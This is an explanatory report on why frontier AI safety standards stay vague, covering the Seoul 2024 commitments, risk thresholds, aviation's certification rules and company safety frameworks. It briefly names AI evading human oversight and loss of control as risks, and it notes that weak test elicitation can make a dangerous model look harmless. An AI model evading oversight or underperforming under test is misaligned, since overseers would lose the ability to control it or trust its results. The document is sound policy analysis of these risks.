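# Why frontier AI safety standards remain vague about what they require

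## What a safety standard has to specify

A safety standard for frontier AI states what the developer of a highly capable AI model must do, precisely enough that an outsider could tell whether the developer did it. Since 2023, governments and companies have made many promises about developing AI safely, in summit declarations, company policies and a few laws. Most of these texts are too vague to meet that definition. They call for "appropriate" measures against "severe" risks without specifying which measures are appropriate, which risks are severe, or who would check whether the developer had done anything.

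### Frontier AI and the risks at issue

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Developers make a model by running very large amounts of data through a neural network and adjusting its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it. A system is the model plus the software around it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the systems built on them.

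The boundary of that category is unclear. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition and lists several rivals, based on relative capability, on capability plus danger, or on the computing power used in training; some people dismiss the term as hype. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, included models that "could possess dangerous capabilities", but conceded that their definition was not precise enough for a regulator to use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) comes closer to a definition an outsider could apply. It includes any general-purpose model or system that trails the best by no more than a year on a broad set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability). Under a relative definition, however, a model can drop out of the category as its rivals improve, without becoming any safer.

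Three dangers dominate the discussion. The first is that AI could help people build biological or chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes models that can supply expert-level laboratory instructions relevant to such weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build them. The second danger is cyberattack, and criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations. The third is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

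Weapons and cyberattacks are cases of misuse, where a person intends the harm. The relevant measure for misuse is uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with the other tools they could get. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found provides little uplift. Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm, so uplift cannot measure that risk.

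### Standards, laws, policies and promises

Rules about these dangers take several legal forms. A technical standard is a detailed specification or method, usually written by an expert body such as the International Organization for Standardization, and is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it. A law is binding, and courts or regulators can enforce it. A company policy binds the company only as far as it chooses, since it can rewrite the policy. The main example in this field is the safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. A non-binding commitment is a public promise by states or companies that no court or regulator can enforce.

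A rule's legal force doesn't determine its precision, since a law can be vague and a voluntary policy can be exact. The label "standard" doesn't guarantee much either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing AI risk management standards mostly address narrow systems and predate frontier ones. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) adds that current AI standards are almost all about process. They prescribe how an organisation should run itself but set no result that its product must achieve.

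### The six parts

Whatever its legal form, a text has to settle six matters before an outsider can tell whether a developer has complied.

- Scope: which developers, models and activities the rule covers. A rule might cover every general-purpose model within a year of the best, including models that a company uses only internally.
- Trigger: the condition that brings a requirement into force. It could be a test result showing that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent.
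- Acceptable risk: how much expected harm may remain. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the UK nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".
- Safeguards: the measures that must lower the risk. Examples are training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, and protecting its weights from theft.
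- Evidence: what the developer must produce to show that the risk is within the limit. This is often the result of an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, together with an account of the elicitation, the effort the testers made to bring out its full ability. A half-hearted test makes a dangerous model look harmless.
- Checking: who examines the evidence, and with what powers. One method is an audit, in which an outside body examines a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria. The broader term, common in agreements between states, is verification: the means by which one party establishes that another is keeping an agreed rule.

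### A standard with every part filled

Civil aviation has had such a text for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify the design of a new airliner, and one of the rules it applies covers failures of onboard systems. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) set the current wording, which applies to equipment and systems installed on large airplanes, with listed exceptions. Any catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. "Catastrophic" means more than one death, usually with the loss of the airplane. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the event to happen even once in the combined service life of all airplanes of that type.

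The rule does not attach a number to "extremely improbable." The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) puts it at an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, at the strict end of a sliding scale. This guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may propose other methods.

| Severity of the failure | What it could involve | Highest allowed probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) |
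|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the airplane | 1 in a billion |

The billion has a humbler origin than its precision suggests. In the 1960s British regulators working on Concorde put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave an allowance of one in ten million for all such failures together. Checking every hazard against a collective total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an airplane had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and split the allowance equally:

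10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because, by its account, airplanes have remained acceptably safe in service. The figure therefore rests on an accident record, a rough estimate and a convenient round assumption, and later experience supported it.

To show compliance, a manufacturer starts with a hazard assessment. Its engineers consider what would happen if each function of the airplane failed or malfunctioned, and classify the result by severity. A catastrophic rating triggers the strictest requirements. The engineers then design in safeguards such as backup systems, separation between components and warnings to the crew. They analyse the design by tracing the effects of each component's failure, and by using a "fault tree" to trace each catastrophe back to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

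Engineers calculate these probabilities from component failure rates. If a backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having already failed unnoticed, and the part it protects fails once in a million hours, the chance of losing both is about one in a billion per hour. Multiplying the two works only if the failures are independent, so the engineers must also check whether a fire, a shared power supply or a maintenance error could disable both at once. Where necessary, they support the analysis with ground, flight or simulator tests. The FAA decides whether the design complies.

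A design that meets the number on paper still fails the FAA's standard if experience indicates that the catastrophe can happen. Where the FAA does not think anyone can calculate a probability, it sets a different kind of requirement. It could not define suitable scenarios for emergency evacuation equipment, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. For complex integrated systems, which nobody can test exhaustively, it accepts a disciplined development process whose rigour rises with the severity of a possible failure.

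All of this depends on things aviation accumulated slowly: knowledge of how parts fail, data on how often they do, accident records, and an authority that can withhold a certificate. The 2024 revision alone responds to four recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents. Ziosi and colleagues note that the FAA, not the individual company, also sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers have much less to draw on. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) contrasts aviation's historical data and known failure modes with AI systems that are new, opaque and changing quickly.

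### Triggers, obligations and three ways to set a trigger

Without reliable risk figures, rules for frontier AI rely heavily on triggers. A requirement needs both a trigger, which is a condition, and an obligation, which is what the developer must do once that condition holds. A hypothetical rule might say that if a model can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent, its developer must withhold it from the public until an outside team has tried and failed to get past its safeguards. The "if" clause is the trigger, and the rest is the obligation. Either part can be vague even when the other is exact, and an exact trigger achieves little if the developer then only has to take "suitable steps".

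The easiest trigger to apply is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives two example thresholds, 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in a former executive order of President Biden. A developer can forecast training compute before training starts, without waiting to test the finished model.

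Compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from refinement after initial training and from extra compute used while the model is running. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold regime attaches a duty to compute used while a model is running. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

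A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. An early example from Anderljung and colleagues is the ability to let a non-expert design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons. Developers can test for this, at least roughly, and Ziosi and colleagues find that capability thresholds are the most common way of judging acceptable risk in frontier AI. But they are an indirect measure of risk, because the harm that follows from an ability also depends on how many people would try to use it, what else they would need, and how good the defences are.

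A risk threshold directly specifies the likelihood and severity of harm that is unacceptable. Aviation's one in a billion is a risk threshold. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a threshold under which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, but they don't give values for X and Y. They judge risk estimates too unreliable to decide matters alone, and recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, derive capability thresholds from them, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds in day-to-day decisions.

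Company documents do not always distinguish the two. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one policy whose "risk thresholds" depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, not on how likely that scenario is.

### A pledge held against the same list

In its 2018 AI principles, quoted by Koessler and colleagues, Google promised that where there was "a material risk of harm" it would "proceed only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", and would add "appropriate safety constraints". The scope is reasonably clear, since the promise covers AI applications that Google designs or deploys. It applies when a risk is "material", but includes no test or figure for deciding which risks are. The comparison of benefits and risks has no unit, and it sets no firm limit on acceptable risk because a large enough expected benefit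 would justify almost any danger. The promise also doesn't specify which safeguards are "appropriate". The only evidence it requires is the company's own belief, and nobody is made responsible for checking.

Koessler and colleagues call this a risk threshold, "albeit a very vague one", and say much depends on how Google puts it into practice. The wording predates the commitments that 16 companies made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, which use the similarly vague terms "severe" and "adequately".

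There are four common explanations for these blanks. The first is that the science is too immature to support a defensible limit, because tests before release do not reliably predict a model's real-world risk, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". The second is that the flexibility is deliberate, because fixing a rule too early could lock in measures that do not work as the technology changes. A third, less charitable explanation is that vagueness lets companies guard information and keep pace with rivals, and lets states avoid constraining their own developers. The fourth is that filling the blanks requires political choices, above all about how much risk a society will accept, which governments could make now.

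## The Seoul summit pledges of 2024 and the search for shared thresholds

Governments started looking for a joint approach to frontier AI in 2023. That November, 28 of them signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) summarises the declaration as recognising an urgent need to understand the risks and manage them collectively. The same year, the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, produced principles and a code of conduct for AI developers through the Hiroshima process.

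The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly wealthy governments, took on the follow-up to the Hiroshima Process. In 2024 it consulted on how to apply the process's code of conduct, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on application of Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. *Projects*, a list of contributions to OECD tools, describes a reporting framework, now in its second version, as a voluntary way for organisations to report how they manage AI risks. Outsiders can read these reports but have no limits to compare them with. Those limits were supposed to come from the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

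### What the companies promised

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu from China. Each pledged to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris. The full text of the eight clauses is available in AGORA, a database of AI policy texts, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

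Under Clause I, companies assess a model's risks before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should also consider results from outside evaluators, again as appropriate. So companies have to do an assessment, but they decide which tests count and how hard the testers try.

Under Clause II, the central clause, companies agree to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also agree to check whether a model has crossed these thresholds, explain how they chose them, and give examples of intolerable situations. Companies can base a threshold on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, how people will use the model, or other factors. It "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, but the clause does not specify who should assess this.

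Under Clause III, companies explain how they will choose safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds. Clauses II and III are circular together, because a risk is intolerable if the safeguards are inadequate, and safeguards are adequate if they keep the risk below intolerable. A company can avoid this circularity only by writing down an actual threshold.

Clause IV contains the firmest promise. If a model's risk reaches the threshold, the company will continue only if it judges that safeguards will bring the risk back down. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can do that, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all. This obligation is strong and fairly exact, but the company itself sets the threshold and makes the judgement.

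Clause V commits companies to keep investing in their ability to carry out the earlier clauses. Clause VI covers accountability, which here means internal governance with assigned roles and enough resources. Under clause VII, companies publish how they are implementing the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as their home governments, as appropriate. Clause VIII has companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to the commitments, so a company could comply by explaining that no outsider does.

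| Part of a standard | What the companies agreed | What each company decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | How to measure "match", and whether a model slightly behind the leader counts |
| Trigger | Risk that meets or exceeds a threshold | The threshold |
| Acceptable risk | Anything below "intolerable" | What "intolerable" means |
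| Safeguards | Examples, such as changing a model's behaviour and securing unreleased weights | Which safeguards to use and how strong they must be |
| Evidence | A risk assessment before deployment | The tests, the elicitation and the method of estimating risk |
| Checking | An explanation of any outside involvement | Whether anyone outside checks |

The parts of the pledges that each company defines for itself are also provisional, because the signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science evolves, provided they give their reasons in public.

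### The states' promise and its deadline

The next day, ministers from 27 states and the EU made a similar promise in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They named two abilities that could create such risks: giving meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They stated an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

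The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* put this more strongly, as a first agreement "to develop shared risk thresholds". In the same release Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, said that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work together on the point at which risks become severe. The companies were also supposed to draw on advice from their home governments and fit their thresholds to international agreements, while the ministers wanted the companies' help in finding theirs. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* said in its headline that the states would "set red lines", but said further down that their statement "lacked specificity".

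Some work did follow. The OECD sought public views in *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, and Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts that autumn. The UK's AI Safety Institute planned a November conference near San Francisco for about 100 invited people, and the UK government listed methods for setting risk thresholds among the conference's possible topics. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the OECD and the institute held a side event on thresholds, which the OECD announced in *Thresholds for Frontier AI*.

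The summit's statement contains no thresholds. In the text on the Prime Minister of Canada's website (2025), the signatories only "note the voluntary commitments" from Bletchley and Seoul. The only risks it describes as such are those to information integrity. Twenty-one of the 27 states that made the promise in Seoul are listed as signatories. The United States and the United Kingdom are not, and Business Standard reported that both had refused to sign. Donelan had promised that the UK would keep "the leading role" in this work, but the UK government had changed since then.

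A year later the subject had disappeared. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, was endorsed by 87 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, and does not contain the words "risk" or "threshold". On security, the countries recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy.

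Companies also made new pledges in New Delhi, on evaluations in more languages and data on how people use AI, as ThePrint reported in *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’*. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists seven of the Seoul signatories among the companies that joined, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Singh, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, describes the series of summits as moving from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to diffusion, adoption and development in New Delhi.

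### The reasons for leaving the thresholds open

The people involved mostly gave scientific reasons. The companies cited "the evolving state of the science", and the ministers wanted more empirical data. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* called the company commitments "only the first step", because the science of AI safety "is young".

The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, the organisers' summary of the Paris side event, describes more specific difficulties. Some participants said that frontier systems are new and keep changing, that there is little data on past incidents, and that a general-purpose system can cause harm in too many ways for anyone to estimate the total easily. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. Participants also discussed values,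 since a threshold defines what counts as safe enough, and a precise probability can hide how much of that definition is a value judgement.

The survey by Schuett and colleagues allows a rough comparison of these explanations. Experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They agreed that reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking (1.23) and that the limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set (1.21). They agreed more strongly that companies may play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). It is easy to agree that conflicts of interest *can* have an influence, so the ranking doesn't prove that interests matter more than science.

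Private-sector respondents were neutral on whether capability thresholds should derive from a level of unacceptable risk (−0.08), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.70). They were also much less supportive of notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50, compared with 1.33 for everyone else). Only about a fifth of the respondents who gave their sector worked in the private sector, so these gaps come from a small group.

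Koessler and colleagues also made a case for deliberate flexibility in a 2024 paper, arguing that a risk threshold avoids locking in premature safety measures because it leaves companies free to choose how to reduce the risk. That is a good reason to leave the safeguards unspecified, but not the limit, since the freedom to choose safeguards depends on having a limit to meet.

Immature science can explain why the ministers had no shared thresholds ready by February 2025, but it explains the later summits less well. If science had been the only obstacle, the governments would probably have reported progress or set a new date in the Paris and New Delhi texts. They moved on to other subjects instead, which suggests that their priorities had changed.

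### What "intolerable" would need to mean

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) still found no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable. The most direct attempt at a definition, in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), includes severe harm to public safety and human rights, economic loss, inequality and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". This definition helps decide which subjects to discuss, but a developer could not test a model against it because it has no quantities and some of its harms have no obvious unit.

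A testable version might read: "In any one year, this model must not add more than 1 in 100,000 to the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people." This wording is invented, but Koessler and colleagues discuss the choices behind nearly every phrase.

A risk threshold that applies "in any one year" needs a smaller number than one covering a longer period, because less can go wrong in a year. Koessler and colleagues suggest twelve months for AI, to match the business cycle, but point out that a biological weapon can take several years to develop. A model that helped start such a project might pass every annual assessment.

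The more sources of risk a limit covers, the higher it can be. US regulators once had separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast), each about 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a single combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which is nearly the same total. An AI risk limit for "this model" covers only one source, so the public's total risk can be higher than the limit. If ten models each reach a limit of 1 in 100,000, the public faces a risk of 1 in 10,000.

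Where a danger already exists, as with cyberattacks, the usual approach is to count only the risk that AI adds. Measuring this "marginal risk" requires a baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use different ones, including human performance. Koessler and colleagues warn about a baseline that includes competitors' models, because each company could then justify recklessness by saying that the others will be reckless too. A limit also needs a rule for deciding which harms the model caused. Counting every harm that would not have happened without the model brings in a huge number of marginal cases, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit might count only direct effects.

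A threshold such as "kills at least 1,000 people" uses deaths, which are easier to count than disruption or lost trust. Regulators often set a separate limit for each size of disaster. A single average would treat one event that kills 1,000 people the same as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each, which many regulators want to avoid.

*"1 in 100,000."* Other industries offer little guidance here, because they disagree enormously. For an event with 1,000 deaths, the yearly chance that regulators accept runs from 1 in a million down to 1 in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues take these examples from an earlier survey:

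| Regulator and activity | Unacceptable yearly chance | Acceptable yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The invented limit falls between the two British figures. In that range, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The same limit is 10,000 times too lax by the Swiss figures.

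Regulators have set such numbers by looking at the risks people already accept in daily life, by copying other industries or, less often, by weighing costs against benefits. Each method involves a judgement about what deaths and benefits are worth. Better evaluations would not settle that judgement or most of the other choices in the sentence, so governments could have made those choices in 2024.

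### One limit and two competent teams

Suppose a government makes these choices and adopts the limit of 1 in 100,000. Two competent teams then assess the same model. Both break the danger into the same four steps and multiply their estimates for each step.

| Step | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts at a mass attack per year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance that the attackers get dangerous help past the safeguards | 1% | 10% |
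| Chance that this help turns failure into success | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that a successful attack kills at least 1,000 people | 10% | 20% |
| **Yearly chance of the event** | **1 in 1,000,000** | **1 in 1,000** |

Team A estimates the model's risk at a tenth of the limit, and Team B estimates it at a hundred times the limit. Both sets of guesses are plausible, and they never differ by more than a factor of ten on any one step, but the differences are factors of 10, 10, 5 and 2, which multiply to 1,000.

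The result therefore depends on which team does the estimate, not on the limit. The teams would still disagree under any limit between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, so a government could spend years negotiating over whether the figure should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 without affecting any release. If the company chooses the team, it has an obvious reason to hire Team A.

Experience will not settle the matter soon either. The chance of ten years without such an event is about 99% if Team B is right and 99.999% if Team A is right, so a decade without one would give hardly any reason to prefer one estimate to the other. Airplane designers can calculate risks from the measured failure rates of components, but nobody has comparable data for most of the steps in this table.

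The government could combine the two estimates, but the result depends on the method. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times the limit. The geometric mean, which averages the powers of ten, is about 1 in 32,000, or roughly three times the limit. Always using the higher estimate would be the most cautious rule, but it would give one pessimistic team a veto. So a usable threshold has to specify who makes the estimate, which scenarios they include, what evidence they use for each step and how they treat disagreement.

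No such method is generally accepted. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on the state of the art and notes that the Seoul commitments, like later laws, leave the method largely undefined. It compares two leading proposals. One maps scenarios from hazard to harm and estimates the likelihood and severity of each. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each step depends on the steps before it.

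The steps in the example depend on one another, because a group skilled enough to get past the safeguards is probably also better at killing large numbers of people. Assessors therefore have to estimate each percentage on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened. Multiplying separate averages could give an answer that is far too low. A network makes the connections explicit and lets assessors update the estimate as test results arrive, but experts still have to supply many of the numbers and find it hard to calibrate them well.

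Some dangers may also be missing from both teams' tables. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that frontier AI involves both events that people can list but cannot assign probabilities to and events that nobody has thought of yet. A better formula for combining known steps would not account for steps that nobody has identified.

Researchers have proposed partial remedies. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to separate assessors, so that nobody can steer the total towards a convenient answer, or having regulators check the company's estimates. Raman and colleagues recommend margins of safety and "good, not perfect" thresholds. In the example, if a government required estimates to be at least a hundred times below the limit, Team A's estimate would fail too, because it is only ten times below.

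A government could also impose a method, much as British aviation regulators did when they chose a round figure of a hundred catastrophic failure conditions. But with events this rare, an AI regulator would have to wait a very long time for experience to confirm its figure.

The surveyed experts were neutral (0.00) on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because risk estimates are so unreliable. They agreed much more strongly (1.49) that it should lead to closer scrutiny, which can still be useful when the estimate is bad.

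### What the pledges achieved

The UK government, quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, defended the company commitments as "a historic first". They did give companies from several continents a common template covering thresholds, safeguards and a procedure for when a model crosses a threshold, all to be set out in a public document. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

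More companies also published safety policies. In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues counted three companies with such policies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A later, undated list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has twelve. Some of the additional nine might have published anyway, but the commitments set them a deadline and gave outsiders grounds to ask about missing policies. METR also names six signatories that had published nothing by then, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, and adds that IBM had only summarised its existing practices.

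Critics had reason to doubt voluntary promises when the companies signed. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the UK institute test their models before release, but Computer Weekly cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet done so. A company could also publish a framework and still leave details unspecified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company 0% for expressing its risk tolerance in numbers.

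The promise companies kept best, to publish a framework by the Paris summit, was also the easiest to check. Outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept its models below an intolerable level of risk, because neither the companies nor the states had agreed what that level was.

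## The safety frameworks companies wrote for themselves

The Seoul pledges left each company to define intolerable risk in its own safety framework. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI and judged voluntary company commitments to have the weakest design. Rost also called them "the actually operative governance mechanism" for the most capable systems. In practice, the closest thing to a safety standard for a frontier model has often been a document that its developer wrote and can change.

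### From a named danger to a decision

A company begins its framework by naming a danger, such as cyberattack, and describing how a model might contribute to it. It derives a capability threshold from that description and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards. Someone at the company then decides whether to release the model, hold it back or stop developing it.

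OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold needs them during development too. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI suspected that its Astra model could do this, ran more evaluations, and confirmed it in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026. It had never given a model this label before, and it released Astra with stronger safeguards.

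A loosely worded framework can still lead a company to declare its own product dangerous, but an outsider could not have reached the same verdict from the wording alone. The framework does not define how many systems count as "many" or how a tester would recognise a well-protected one, and it requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

### What the twelve policies share

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the twelve published policies. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover protecting model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven say the company intends to bring out a model's full ability during tests, so the other five companies could clear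 a model after a weak test without breaking a commitment.

METR counted whether a policy contains each element, not whether the element is exact. xAI's policy, for instance, outlines numerical thresholds that the company "may utilize". Microsoft sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk using descriptions instead of numbers, and defends this as offering "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the field is young.

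The companies also disagree about what to guard against. Most of their frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but Cohere's is mainly about everyday harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination.

### One threshold in three wordings

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for the automation of AI research. They worry that models able to do the work of AI researchers would speed up the development of better models, so that the other dangers would arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them.

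The Anthropic wording in the table comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. The OpenAI wording is one of the company's tests for the Critical level, as given in an online critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. The Google DeepMind phrase is from its February 2025 framework, as quoted by Collman, Rogero and Brewer in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Version 3.0 of that framework, which came later, still has a separate set of thresholds for AI research.

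| Company | What counts | What an outsider could not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress runs at "double the rate" of the past because of automation | "aggregate capabilities", "plausible", "substantially attributable" |
| OpenAI | Generational improvements come five times as fast, for several months | "generational improvement", "several months" |
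| Google DeepMind | Models can speed up AI progress "to potentially destabilizing levels" | "potentially destabilizing" |

Anthropic's version is the most detailed. It defines a competitive cost as one within a factor of five, and it gives an example of doubling. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

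The arithmetic is exact, but it depends on imprecise inputs. Anthropic doesn't say how to measure "aggregate capabilities", and one of its baselines is the progress it would have expected without much help from AI, which nobody can observe. Someone also has to judge whether automation caused the doubling, rather than the people the company was hiring and the chips it was buying at the same time.

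Anthropic has had trouble wording its threshold for how much AI speeds up AI progress. In February 2026 the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic revised it in April because readers could take it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress much less. In July it decided that AI would not meet the threshold if it helped enormously but the pace of progress stayed level because everything else was slowing down. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

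The critique of OpenAI's threshold is that it would take effect too late. If progress ran at five times the old pace for seven months, almost three years' worth would occur before the company had to respond. The proposed replacement uses METR's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. OpenAI would halt when the horizon passed two months, as measured by an independent body. An outsider could apply that rule, but the choice of two months would still be a guess.

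Anthropic's threshold was tested in autumn 2026, when the company gave METR confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but called it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure too. The public cannot weigh that evidence because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of what METR found most informative.

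Days later Anthropic announced two different results. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a document of 9 November in which the company did not consider its newest model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended share prospectus, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on "what we expect from future models". Zinner points out that both can be true. But the policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If the company has met the threshold but no existing model has, an outsider cannot easily tell whether that duty has begun.

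Better drafting would have helped with that last problem, but it would not have helped METR much, since its reviewers had access and expertise and still could not settle the matter. Their difficulty is good evidence that immature science partly explains the vagueness, at least for this threshold. The redactions are evidence that commercial secrecy does too.

### What the companies changed, and why

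Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was in some ways its most exact. It required tests every three months, set aside 1% of compute for elicitation and called for a sixfold safety buffer between tested models and dangerous ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

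In October 2024 Anthropic extended the testing interval to six months and replaced the elicitation and buffer figures with general requirements. It explained that the three-month schedule had produced rushed tests, that specific methods go out of date, and that the science could not yet support a precise buffer. The same revision added the AI research threshold and more internal review. Collman and colleagues noticed that it also dropped a promise to plan the company's finances for a possible pause. In a small revision in May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from one of the security standards, reasoning that theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the risk.

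The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations by itself. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, but concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

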